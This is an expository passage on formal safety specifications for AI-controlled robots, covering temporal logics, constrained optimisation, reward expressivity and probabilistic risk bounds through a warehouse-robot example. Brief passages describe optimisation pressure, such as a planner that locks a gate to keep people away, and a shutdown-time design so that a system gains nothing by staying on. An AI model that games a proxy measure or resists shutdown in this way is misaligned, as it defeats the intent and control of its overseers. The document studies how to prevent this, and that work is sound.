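The part before ∧ is a safety property, since moving before a reset violates it permanently. The part after it is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property splits this way, and a short argument shows why. Given a property P, let S be the set of traces that have no bad prefix for P, and let Q contain every trace that is in P or outside S. The traces in both S and Q are exactly those in P. S is a safety property by construction. To see that Q is a liveness property, take any finite sequence. If some continuation of it satisfies P, that continuation is in Q. If none does, the sequence is a bad prefix, so all its continuations lie outside S and therefore in Q.

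Safety and liveness properties need different proofs. To prove a safety property, an engineer finds a condition that is true at the start, that every step preserves, and that excludes the bad event. To prove a liveness property, the engineer finds a quantity that can't decrease forever, such as the number of cells between the robot and the loading bay, and shows that it keeps decreasing until the good event happens. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, connect these techniques to the structure of a property's Büchi automaton and use that structure to split the property into its safety and liveness parts.

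A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For "The parcel arrives within 30 steps", a bad prefix is any opening stretch of 31 states, counting the starting state, without a delivery. A program that watches the robot can report a missed deadline, but it can never report a violation of F delivered. The deadline is also closer to what the manager means, because F delivered holds no matter how late the parcel arrives. But the manager has to choose the number of steps, and a parcel that arrives one step late counts as a violation.

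An engineer can ensure that every formula is a safety property by restricting the operators. *Modelling Mutual Exclusion in a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2021) proves that and, or, G, W and a form of "next" always give safety properties when applied to safety properties. The allowed formulas are built with these operators from atomic propositions and their negations. The final alarm formula has this form, since alarm → φ is the same as ¬alarm ∨ φ, but the version with U does not.

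The verdict can also depend on how the end of a log is treated. Suppose a log stops in the state where the alarm first sounds, with the robot still driving. Under Alpern and Schneider's convention, the last state repeats forever, so the robot keeps driving with the alarm sounding and breaks the rule. Roy and Huang use a version of LTL for finite traces in which Xφ is false in the last state, so the rule would be violated even if the robot were standing still. Amjad and colleagues' treatment is better for a run still in progress. They treat the log as the start of an infinite trace and give a verdict only if every continuation would lead to the same one, so this log has no verdict yet.

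Writers on AI use "safety" more broadly, to mean freedom from serious harm of any kind. Some formal safety properties have little to do with harm. Alpern and Schneider give "first come, first served" as an example, and serving a queue out of order rarely hurts anyone. Some requirements that protect lives are liveness properties instead, such as "a defibrillator eventually reaches a worker who collapses."

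### Measuring the margin with signal temporal logic

An LTL formula that forbids touching a worker is satisfied equally by a robot that passes two centimetres away and one that passes two metres away. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measured quantities, such as distance and speed, over continuous time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators can include a time window in brackets. Tumova's example, a robot that must recharge at least every ten minutes, is written G F₍₀,₁₀₎ recharge, with the window in minutes.

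STL gives a verdict and also a number, called the robustness or margin, which measures how far the trace was from the boundary between obeying and breaking the rule. For a statement such as d > 2, the margin at one moment is d − 2. "Always" takes the smallest margin over its window, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

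Let d be the distance in metres between the robot and the nearest person, and let the rule be "always more than 2 metres away", or G(d > 2). If the distances are 5, 3.1 and 2.4 metres, the margin is

min(5 − 2, 3.1 − 2, 2.4 − 2) = min(3, 1.1, 0.4) = +0.4

If the distance then dips to 1.5 metres, the margin falls to −0.5. The trace obeys the rule if the margin is positive and breaks it if the margin is negative. Tumova gives a similar example in which a robot must stay more than one unit away from an object. Its closest approaches on three paths are 1.5, 1.1 and 0.3 units, so the margins are 0.5, 0.1 and −0.7.

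The margin helps when measurements are imprecise. If the distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres, a margin of +0.4 shows that the true distances at those moments also obeyed the rule. What happened between the readings is less certain. Suppose they were a second apart, with the robot moving at up to 2 metres a second and the worker at up to 1.4. The distance can then change by at most 3.4 metres a second. Between the readings of 3.1 and 2.4 metres, it could have fallen as low as

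(3.1 + 2.4 − 3.4) / 2 = 1.05 metres

and risen again, as it would if the two had passed each other. The engineer would have to read the sensor more often to rule this out.

Because "always" keeps only the smallest value, the margin is the same for one dip to 1.5 metres as for a whole shift at 1.5 metres. The margin also depends on units. If a rule combines a distance with a speed limit, the smaller of the two margins may be in metres or in metres per second, and measuring distance in centimetres would multiply the distance margin by a hundred and leave the speed margin unchanged. The engineer has to rescale the quantities before comparing them, and in choosing the scale decides how serious each kind of violation is.

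### Common patterns

Most people who write specifications can reuse known formula patterns. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources in areas including hardware, avionics, databases and operating systems. Of these, 511 (92%) fitted a small set of patterns. The table gives the LTL forms of the five simplest patterns when they apply to the whole trace.

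| Pattern | LTL form | Specifications in the survey | Warehouse example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response: S follows every P | G(P → F S) | 245 | Every order leads to a delivery |
| Universality: P is always true | G P | 119 | The robot stays below its speed limit |
| Absence: P is never true | G ¬P | 85 | The robot and a person never share the aisle |
| Existence: P is true at some point | F P | 26 | The robot eventually reaches the loading bay |
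| Precedence: S comes before any P | ¬P W S | 26 | The gate locks before the robot enters |

The most common pattern, response, is a liveness property, so many of the people who wrote these specifications were stating what a system must do as well as what it must not do. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the 555 specifications, so the sample was not random. Still, response, universality and absence were also the most common patterns among the specifications written by other people. About 10 of the 555 were clearly wrong, because the formula either didn't match its description or made no sense.

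Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the trace to which it applies: the whole trace, before an event, after an event, between two events, or after one event until another. About 80% of the specifications applied to the whole trace. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, the pattern authors' reference table, gives the formula for universality "after Q until R" as G(Q ∧ ¬R → (P W R)). Replacing Q, R and P with alarm, reset and stopped gives a formula equivalent to the alarm rule with W, which also requires an instant stop. The companion *Property Specification Pattern Notes* give the remedy described above, a "next" operator that exempts the state in which the scope begins.

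A pattern is most useful when the formula is hard to write by hand. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a lift arrive at a floor at most twice between being called to that floor and opening its doors there. In LTL this takes five nested untils. An engineer can instead look up the "bounded existence" pattern and fill in the propositions.

*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019) extends the idea to robots, with patterns for patrolling, avoiding places and reacting to events, and provides a tool that generates the formulas. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, combine both collections into one library for robots. Copying from such a library can still go wrong. Their "avoid until" pattern uses the strong U where Dwyer and colleagues' version uses W, so if an engineer used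 it for the gate rule, a broken lock would count as a violation by the robot. They also list G(person → hold) for a mine rover that must hold still when a person is near, which gives the rover no time step in which to brake. In one of their catalogues, "avoid" takes a single proposition, so it can't directly express a rule against two things being true together, such as the rule about sharing the aisle. The engineer could get around this by defining one proposition that means "the robot and a person are both in the aisle".

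### What LTL cannot express

Because an LTL formula is checked against one trace at a time, LTL can't express the kind of security policy that Clarkson and Schneider studied. Suppose the robot's movements must not reveal whether a parcel contains medicine, because a thief might be watching. There are two routes and two kinds of parcel, which makes four possible traces. A robot that always uses the aisle reveals nothing, so any acceptable rule must allow both of its traces. A robot that always takes the long route also reveals nothing, so the rule must allow all four traces. But then it also allows a robot that uses the aisle for medicine and the long route for everything else, which reveals exactly which parcels contain medicine. Every LTL formula defines a set of allowed traces, and no such set can exclude this robot without also excluding a harmless one.

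HyperLTL, which *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced, adds the ability to name several traces in one formula. If x stands for everything the robot receives apart from the parcel's contents, the requirement becomes

∀π ∀π′ (G(x_π = x_π′) → G(position_π = position_π′))

This means that any two traces that agree on x throughout must also agree on the robot's position throughout. *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes a way to check such formulas with ordinary LTL, by running two copies of the system side by side and treating the pair as a single system. This makes the model much larger, since two copies of the 800-state warehouse have 800² = 640,000 states. The method works for formulas about all pairs of traces, but it doesn't carry over directly to requirements that for every trace, another of a certain kind must exist.

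A limit on a probability, such as "the robot shares the aisle with a person in at most one run in 10,000", cannot be expressed in this logic, for the same reason as a limit on the average delivery time. Probabilistic logics interpret such statements over all possible futures and their probabilities. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) extends the definitions of safety and liveness to these logics. Under its definitions, a statement that a sequence of events has a probability of at most 0.5 can be a safety property, while the same statement with "less than 0.5" is neither a safety nor a liveness property.

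LTL also can't express some simple kinds of counting. No LTL formula expresses "the robot reports its position in every second state, and may or may not report in the others", although an automaton that alternates between two states can check it. The engineer can again extend the state, this time with a bit that switches between 0 and 1 at every step, and write G(bit = 0 → report).

Counterfactual statements are harder to express in temporal logic. After a shift in which nobody entered the aisle, the manager might ask whether the robot would have stopped if somebody had. The log satisfies "whenever a person enters, the robot stops", but only because nobody entered, so it gives no evidence about what the robot would have done. A verifier can use the world model to examine traces in which a person does enter. But to answer the manager's question about that shift, someone must also decide what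 else would have been the same, such as the robot's position and speed when the imaginary worker stepped in.

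## Combining prohibitions with a utility function

A warehouse robot can obey every prohibition by staying on its shelf. A deadline would require it to deliver but give it no reason to deliver early, so the engineer still needs a utility function. The engineer must then decide what the robot should do when breaking a prohibition would increase utility.

Engineers can subtract a penalty from the utility for each violation, maximise utility subject to a limit on violations, or rank the rules so that no gain on a lower rule makes up for a loss on a higher one. These methods can produce different behaviour from the same utility function and rules.

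### The two routes in numbers

Suppose a delivered parcel is worth 20 and each step costs 1. The short route through the aisle takes 4 steps and the long route takes 10. The prohibition is that the robot never hits anyone, or G ¬collision. In the engineer's world model, 2% of trips on the short route lead to a collision, and none on the long route do. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the parcel arrives on time even after a collision. The utilities are

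short route: 20 − 4 = 16
long route: 20 − 10 = 10

A robot that maximises utility alone always takes the short route, and hits somebody once in 50 trips on average.

### A penalty for each collision

If the engineer subtracts a penalty c for each collision, the short route has an expected utility of 16 − 0.02c. The long route is better when this is less than 10, so the penalty must exceed

(16 − 10) / 0.02 = 300

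With a penalty of 400, the short route scores 8 and the robot goes round.

Suppose business picks up and the manager doubles the cost of each step to 2. The utilities before penalties become 12 and 0, and the threshold rises to 12 / 0.02 = 600. The penalty is still 400, so the short route scores 12 − 8 = 4 and the long route scores 0. The robot therefore goes back to driving through the aisle, even though nobody changed the part of the utility function that concerns safety.

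Taking the risk is the right decision if a collision really is only as bad as losing 400 points and time has become more valuable, but the manager probably never meant to make that trade. Each step lasts a second and originally lost the robot one point, so a penalty of 300 made hitting a worker equivalent to five minutes of driving. Nobody would arrive at that figure by asking how bad an injury is, and the engineer chose it because it made the robot go round.

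Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this objection to fixed penalties in deep learning generally. A penalty sets how much weight the requirement gets relative to the goal, but it doesn't directly set the level of compliance. In one of their experiments, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty sizes across six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average to within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest penalties left it too low, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. A finer search might have found a suitable value, but each attempt requires training the model again. In another task, which required removing half of a network's parameters, the search took seven full training runs.

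Their argument about accountability matters more for safety rules. Anyone can check whether a system meets a 0.1% cap on collisions, and can see that raising the cap to 0.5% relaxes the rule. Lowering a penalty from 400 to 250 also relaxes the rule, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit preferences with no clear threshold. For example, a manager may want the robot to make less noise but be unable to name an unacceptable level to use as a cap.

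### A cap on collisions

The usual mathematical setting for a cap is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget, and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the budget. In the warehouse, a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. If a trip has at most one collision, its expected total cost is the probability of a collision.

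Suppose the manager sets the budget at 0.1% per trip. Let p be the share of trips on which the robot takes the short route. Then

average utility = 16p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 6p
probability of a collision = 0.02p ≤ 0.001

The cap limits p to at most 0.05, so the best policy takes the short route 5% of the time and averages 10 + 6 × 0.05 = 10.3.

Doubling the step cost changes the average to 12p, which is 0.6 at the cap, but leaves the best p at 5%. The constraint protects people in the aisle from changes in the utility function, but it doesn't ensure that parcels are delivered. At a step cost of 3, the short route is worth 8 and the long route −10. If the robot may also leave a parcel on the shelf, for a utility of 0, it would deliver only the 5% that it can send through the aisle. If the parcels have to arrive, the manager needs another constraint that requires delivery.

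A robot that maximises utility under a cap also tends to take as much risk as the cap allows. If the true risk on the short route is 4% rather than 2%, the 5% policy causes collisions on 0.2% of trips, twice what the manager allowed. The engineer can leave room for such errors by giving the optimiser a lower cap than the manager requires.

### The price of the constraint

The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier λ to the constraint and form the Lagrangian:

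L(p, λ) = 10 + 6p − λ(0.02p − 0.001)

At λ = 300, the terms containing p cancel, and L equals 10.3 for every p. Raising p always improves L when λ is below 300, and lowering p does when λ is above 300. The multiplier equals the penalty threshold because the robot is indifferent between the routes at that value.

It also measures how fast the average rises as the cap is loosened. If the manager raises the cap from 0.1% to 0.2%, the robot can take the short route on 10% of trips, and the average rises from 10.3 to 10.6. The gain of 0.3 is 300 times the extra 0.001 of collision probability. Lowering the cap to zero reduces the average by 0.3, which is equivalent to about a third of a second of driving per trip. A manager who sees that figure may well decide to close the aisle to the robot.

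A fixed penalty can't reproduce the 5% policy. With a penalty of 299 the robot always takes the short route, with 301 it never does, and with exactly 300 every mixture of the two scores the same. Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no penalty makes the right answer even tie for best. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below some limit ε. The answer is the x at which sin x = ε. But the penalised version, cos x + c sin x, is smallest at π/2 when c is below 1, at 0 when c is above 1, and at both when c equals 1.

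Training methods based on the Lagrangian adjust the multiplier λ during training. It usually starts at zero, rises while the policy exceeds the cap, and falls while the policy is under it. In the warehouse, a round of training in which the robot always takes the short route raises λ in proportion to 0.02 − 0.001 = 0.019. A round in which it always takes the long route lowers λ in proportion to 0.001. Once λ reaches about 300, the robot alternates, with 19 rounds on the long route for each round on the short one. Averaged over rounds, it takes the short route the correct 5% of the time, but within any single round it always takes the same route. An engineer who stops training at the wrong moment therefore gets a robot that always takes the short route through the aisle.

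Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that such oscillation is a problem and recommend damping the updates. On their 70% task, which didn't need damping, the method hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, and its accuracy there was 84%. The closest fixed penalty reached 74%. The method made training runs about 5% longer. A constraint that holds on the training data may still fail on new data, though the same is true of a penalty.

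### Why a user may dislike the coin toss

The policy that averages 10.3 has to choose its route at random. This also holds beyond the warehouse example. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the optimal policy of a constrained Markov decision process as randomised, and *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that policies without randomness are suboptimal when there are finitely many states and actions.

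In *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, McMahan (2024) objects that randomized policies can behave undesirably, and asks the reader to imagine a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A warehouse worker could raise the same objection. The cap limits the average risk over all trips, but anyone in the aisle during the 5% of trips that take the dangerous route faces the full 2% risk. After an accident, the manager would have to explain that the robot took that route because of a random number. Even with a small cap per trip, the risk adds up over many trips.

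Giving up the randomness loses little here, since always taking the long route averages 10, but in larger problems it makes the calculation much harder. McMahan explains that finding the best random policy under a limit on expected cost is computationally easy, while finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. McMahan's algorithm finds, in a reasonable time, a deterministic policy as close to the best one as the engineer asks. It also handles stricter limits, such as requiring every possible run to stay within the budget, so that a car never runs out of fuel on a fixed route.

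*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes another approach, in which the system learns with randomness that the engineer switches off before deployment. The proof that this leads to the best deterministic policy depends on how the randomness enters the policy. This approach wouldn't preserve the 5% policy, because without the coin toss the robot has to take the same route every time.

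When the states and actions are continuous, deterministic policies are sufficient. For example, if parcels come in every possible weight, the robot can send the lightest 5% through the aisle and the rest around it. Anyone can then predict the route from the parcel, but the average risk to the worker in the aisle is the same as with the coin toss.

### A strict ranking of rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a system of ranked rules they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule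 that x violates less.

A car may have no choice but to break a rule, so Censi and colleagues measure how badly it breaks each one. They measure a breach of the speed limit by how long the car spends above it, and a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body. Braking therefore reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid the collision. If an obstacle blocks the lane and the only way to avoid it is to cross a double line, the car crosses the line because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

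The rules in a rulebook can be partially ordered. If nobody has decided whether staying in lane matters more than keeping a wide distance from a parked car, the rulebook can leave the two unranked, and either choice is acceptable. Engineers can later add a priority, append a new rule at the bottom, or merge equally ranked rules into a weighted sum. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these changes reverses a preference already in the rulebook. A company could start from a national rulebook and fill in its own details without weakening the national part. Merging rules into a weighted sum brings back the problem of choosing penalties, but only among rules of equal rank.

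In one experiment, the ranking of the rules changed what a car did in a simulated emergency. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of the car, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second, and braking alone could not prevent a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and the impact was gentler. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, with a harder impact. Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, rather than engineers, should settle such priorities after public debate. Their production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that full coverage of driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take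 about 200.

In the warehouse, an engineer could rank a low probability of collision first and utility second. The robot then takes the long route, however large the penalty for each step. But under a strict ranking, the robot will also accept any delay to avoid even the slightest additional risk. Suppose the long route carries a one-in-a-million risk of collision, while staying parked carries no risk and has a utility of 0. The robot will then stay parked, so once again it never moves.

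| | Penalty of 400 | Cap of 0.1% per trip | Collisions ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, two routes | Long route | Short route on 5% of trips | Long route |
| Step cost doubled | Short route | Short route on 5% of trips | Long route |
| Original step cost, long route has a one-in-a-million risk, parking allowed | Long route | Short route on just under 5% of trips | Stays parked |

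A cap of zero would also keep the robot parked in the last case. The engineer can let the robot move by treating every risk below a small threshold as zero, which turns the top of the ranking into a cap at that threshold.

### When no policy obeys every rule

Suppose the manager requires that the robot never collide and that it deliver within eight steps. The short route can cause a collision and the long route takes ten steps, so no policy satisfies both rules. A robot trained with penalties will still settle on one of the routes, and the manager will have to measure its behavior to learn which rule it breaks. A method that works with constraints can report the conflict. McMahan's algorithm returns "Infeasible" if no policy fits the budget, and Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that keeps growing often means its constraint can't be satisfied.

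That report is most useful before the robot starts work, while the manager can still extend the deadline, move the shelf or close the aisle to people. It is useless to a robot that is already in the aisle when a worker steps in. The trace then violates G ¬(in_aisle ∧ person_in_aisle) whatever the robot does next, so the formula no longer distinguishes braking from speeding up. Censi and colleagues use no concept of infeasibility because, they argue, a car facing only bad outcomes must still choose the least bad one.

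An engineer can use both methods, with constraints to decide which policies are acceptable to deploy and a ranking with graded violations to decide what the robot does once it can no longer satisfy those constraints. For the warehouse, the ranking might put the force of an impact first, then the time spent sharing the aisle, and the parcel last.

### What a reward function cannot express

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward is normally Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state, but not on earlier history. The system maximises the expected sum of these rewards, usually with later ones discounted.

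*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of tasks that no Markov reward captures. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, and no Markov reward makes these four better than all others. A smaller example has two states and two actions, and the system must choose a different action in each state. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, each action must be optimal in each state. Choosing the same action in both states then also earns the maximum, although the task forbids it.

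Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known finite environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on randomly generated tasks in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks were impossible to express, so the problem isn't confined to contrived cases. Adding information to the state often solves it. If the grid's state also records the direction of the first move, a reward can penalise any departure from that direction, just as one bit of memory turned the gate rule into a forbidden region. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that constructing extra state resolves one of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples.

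Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule combining several rewards only if that rule amounts to a weighted sum. This excludes caps and strict rankings, apart from trivial cases, and adding extra state doesn't remove the limitation.

The warehouse example shows why a cap fails the test. Suppose three policies send 0%, 5% and 10% of trips through the aisle. Under the cap of 0.1%, the 5% policy is best, because it earns more than the 0% policy and the 10% policy breaks the cap. With a penalty of c per collision, a policy that sends a fraction p of trips through the aisle scores 10 + (6 − 0.02c)p. As p grows, this score rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so it can't be higher at 5% than at both 0% and 10%.

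An engineer might object that only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate concede that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. A penalty of 301, for example, makes the long route optimal. But they argue that training in a complicated environment seldom finds the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. This is a good reason to worry about a large neural network, but it matters little for a grid of 800 states, where a planner can compute the optimum exactly.

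Skalse and Abate prove similar limits for aversion to risk. A manager might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a curved function to the total, but for the usual discount rates no Markov reward reproduces the curved total in every environment. Another example is the instruction that the robot must always be able to return to its starting point. In a known building, an engineer can list the states with no way back and penalise them, but a different building needs a different list. LTL can't express this instruction either, because a formula describes what happens along a trace, while the instruction concerns what could have happened.

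### Specifications that a system can fully satisfy

The difference between a limit and a score also matters for very capable systems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounded reward functions as a special case of a safety specification, but exclude unbounded ones. They want to relieve what they call optimisation pressure, so they require a specification that a system could, in principle, satisfy completely.

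A robot told to keep at least two metres from people fully complies when it is three metres away. A robot told to keep as far from people as possible can always do better, and a capable planner might discover that locking the gate keeps people further away. Maximising a measure is dangerous because most measures are proxies. Distance from people, for example, is a reasonable indicator of safety until a machine starts to maximise it. Dalrymple and colleagues invoke Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

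Putting an upper bound on a utility function doesn't remove the incentive to keep increasing it. For example, the score 1 − 1/d, where d is the distance in metres, never exceeds 1, but a robot can always raise it by moving further away. The specification needs to set a score that counts as enough.

Adding a utility function brings some of the pressure back, as the robot that uses up its whole collision allowance shows. The manager could reduce it by asking for an average utility of at least 10 rather than the highest possible. Every policy that takes the short route on up to 5% of trips would then be acceptable, and the engineer could choose the one with no collisions. In comments on a related safety plan, Dalrymple, known online as davidad, keeps the two parts separate. A proof must show that the policy satisfies a specification in probabilistic temporal logic, while a scoring function guides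 the search for policies. The function gives no credit for anything that happens after a set shutdown time, so the system has nothing to gain by staying on.

### What a system can learn by trial and error

The route calculation used a known collision rate. A robot that learns by trial and error has to discover such rates, and for many temporal formulas no amount of experience fixed in advance is enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use a standard criterion called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). An algorithm meets it if, with high probability, it finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the environment and the precision and confidence required. They prove that an algorithm can meet it in every environment only for formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed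 number of steps, which excludes both F delivered and G ¬collision.

A variation on their argument fits the warehouse. Suppose the robot can wait for its next job in one of two places. In one of them, falling stock hits the robot with probability p in each step, and the other is safe, but the robot doesn't know which is which. Under a rule that nothing may ever hit it, the choice decides everything. Over an infinite future, the robot is certain to be hit in the dangerous place, however small p is, and certain not to be in the safe one. Until something falls, the two places look the same, and the robot can only guess. To keep its chance of choosing wrongly at or below δ, it needs at least

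N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

steps of experience. For δ = 10%, that is about 1,600 steps if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, it can never tell whether it has waited long enough. Yang, Littman and Carbin saw the same pattern when they ran existing learning algorithms, which needed far more samples as the critical probability fell.

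The simplest remedy is a finite horizon. If the rule covers one eight-hour shift, or 28,800 steps, a risk of one in a million per step gives the robot less than a 3% chance of being hit, so a robot that overlooks this hazard is still close to optimal. Yang, Littman and Carbin prove that every formula with a fixed horizon is learnable in their sense.

Discounting has a similar effect, because it makes the distant future count for little. They conjecture, but don't prove, that several discounted versions of LTL objectives are learnable too. However, discounting also gives late violations less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a collision 500 steps from now has less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, so the robot may learn to postpone a collision rather than avoid it.

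The engineer can also supply knowledge that the robot would otherwise have to gather. A guarantee becomes possible if someone knows the smallest nonzero probability of any event in the environment. If the engineer has a complete world model, a planner can use it, and the theorem doesn't apply. The guarantee then depends on how the model's 2% figure was obtained.

Recent methods mostly accept weaker guarantees and focus on reducing violations in practice. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of the ideas above and applies them to PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. An automaton built from the formula monitors each run for violations. The method converts these violations into costs, and a Lagrangian multiplier adjusts their weight during training. For the alarm rule, the automaton would record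 that an alarm had not yet been reset, and each step in which the robot moved before the reset would incur a cost.

In tests that included the driving simulator CARLA, the method consistently produced fewer violations than leading alternatives and performed competitively on the tasks. But some violations remained, so the method does not fully enforce a prohibition. The policy also learns from the violations it commits, so it must be trained in a simulator or with a shield that blocks forbidden actions.

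Other researchers are extending what such systems can learn. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) cites two methods from the same year. DeepLTL, by Jackermeier and Abate, is meant to train an agent to satisfy complex LTL specifications across many tasks. The other, by Shah and colleagues, is for optimising a policy under an LTL constraint.

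## Stating how much risk is allowed

The formula G ¬collision forbids every trace that contains a collision, however unlikely the trace is. If the world model includes brakes that fail once in ten million stops, or a worker who trips in front of the wheels, any robot that drives near people breaks the rule in some trace. An engineer can keep such events in the model and set a maximum probability of collision, as the manager did with the cap of 0.1% per trip. Deleting them from the model could make it possible to prove that collisions never happen, but the proof would ignore the events that injure people.

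### A probability bound in temporal logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994, can express such a limit as a formula. Its main operator, as Katoen explains in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, is P_J(φ), where φ is a condition on traces and J is a threshold on their probability. The formulas apply to a discrete-time Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability for each possible next state. A state satisfies P_J(φ) if the traces that start there and satisfy φ have a total probability within J. The verdict is therefore still yes or no. For a trip of ten steps, the manager's limit is

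P≤0.001 (F≤10 collision)

which means that the probability of a collision within ten steps is at most 0.1%.

A model checker can calculate this probability by working backwards from the end of the trip. Suppose the robot has a 0.5% chance of hitting someone in each of the four steps it spends in the aisle. With one of these steps left, the probability of a collision is x₁ = 0.005. With one more step to go, the robot either hits someone at once or gets through and faces the remaining risk:

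xₖ₊₁ = 0.005 + 0.995 xₖ

The values for two, three and four steps are 0.009975, 0.014925 and 0.01985. The risk at the entrance to the aisle is therefore about 2%, and the formula is false.

PCTL also allows one probability inside another:

P≥1 (G (alarm → P≥0.98 (F≤2 stopped)))

Whenever the alarm sounds, the robot must have at least a 98% chance of coming to a stop within two steps. The 98% minimum applies separately to each state in which the alarm sounds. If the states record whether the floor is wet, good braking on a dry floor can't make up for poor braking on a wet one.

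### The period a bound covers

A risk of 0.1% per trip sounds small, but if the trips are independent, the chance of at least one collision in 1,000 trips is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

A robot that makes 20 trips a day completes 1,000 trips in 50 days, and a fleet of 50 such robots completes that many in one day. To keep the total risk over 1,000 trips to 0.1%, the manager would have to limit the risk per trip to about one in a million.

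The 63% figure assumes that the trips are independent. Suppose instead that one robot in 1,000 has a manufacturing fault that makes it collide on every trip, and the others never collide. A robot picked at random then has a 0.1% risk of collision on each trip and the same 0.1% risk over all 1,000 trips. The one-in-a-million limit per trip keeps the risk over 1,000 trips to at most 0.1% whether or not the trips are independent, because the total risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks.

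Any robot that runs forever with the same small risk of collision at every step will violate a bound with no time period, such as P≤0.001 (F collision). The period should be meaningful to the people at risk. Dalrymple and colleagues point to societal risk curves, which state how often per year society will tolerate accidents of each size. They also report bridge failures per decade. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

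Testing alone can rarely show that a robot meets a limit of one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This estimate is too generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing that test. Reaching 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. The warehouse would need three million trips without a collision, which would take its 50 robots more than eight years.

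Engineers therefore calculate small risks from larger ones that they can measure. If a camera and a laser scanner each miss one person in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But a worker crouching behind a pallet is hard for both to detect, so the true rate could be much higher.

### The ARIA specification, term by term

The limits so far count every collision. Dalrymple's 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI, the ARIA programme, contains an example that counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing:

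E_ω∼Ω ( ∃v : Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

The symbols have these meanings:

- ω is one way of settling everything the model leaves to chance, such as when a worker sets off and whether the brakes slip. Ω is the probability distribution that ω comes from.
- S is the place in the world model where a controller goes. WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω) is the history that results when the AI is in control and chance turns out as ω. The second history has the same ω but a controller that does nothing.
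- Harmed(v) is true of a history if person v comes to harm in it.
- ∃v means that there is at least one such person.
- E is the average over all ω. The condition in brackets counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so its average is a probability.

Suppose the engineer simulates 1,000,000 runs with the robot in control, and somebody is harmed in 150 of them. The engineer then repeats every run with the same ω but with the robot inactive. In 90 of the 150 runs, the same person is harmed anyway, for instance because a forklift hits them. That leaves 60 runs, which is below the limit of 100 in 1,000,000. The robot would fail a limit of 10⁻⁴ on all harm, because all 150 runs would count.

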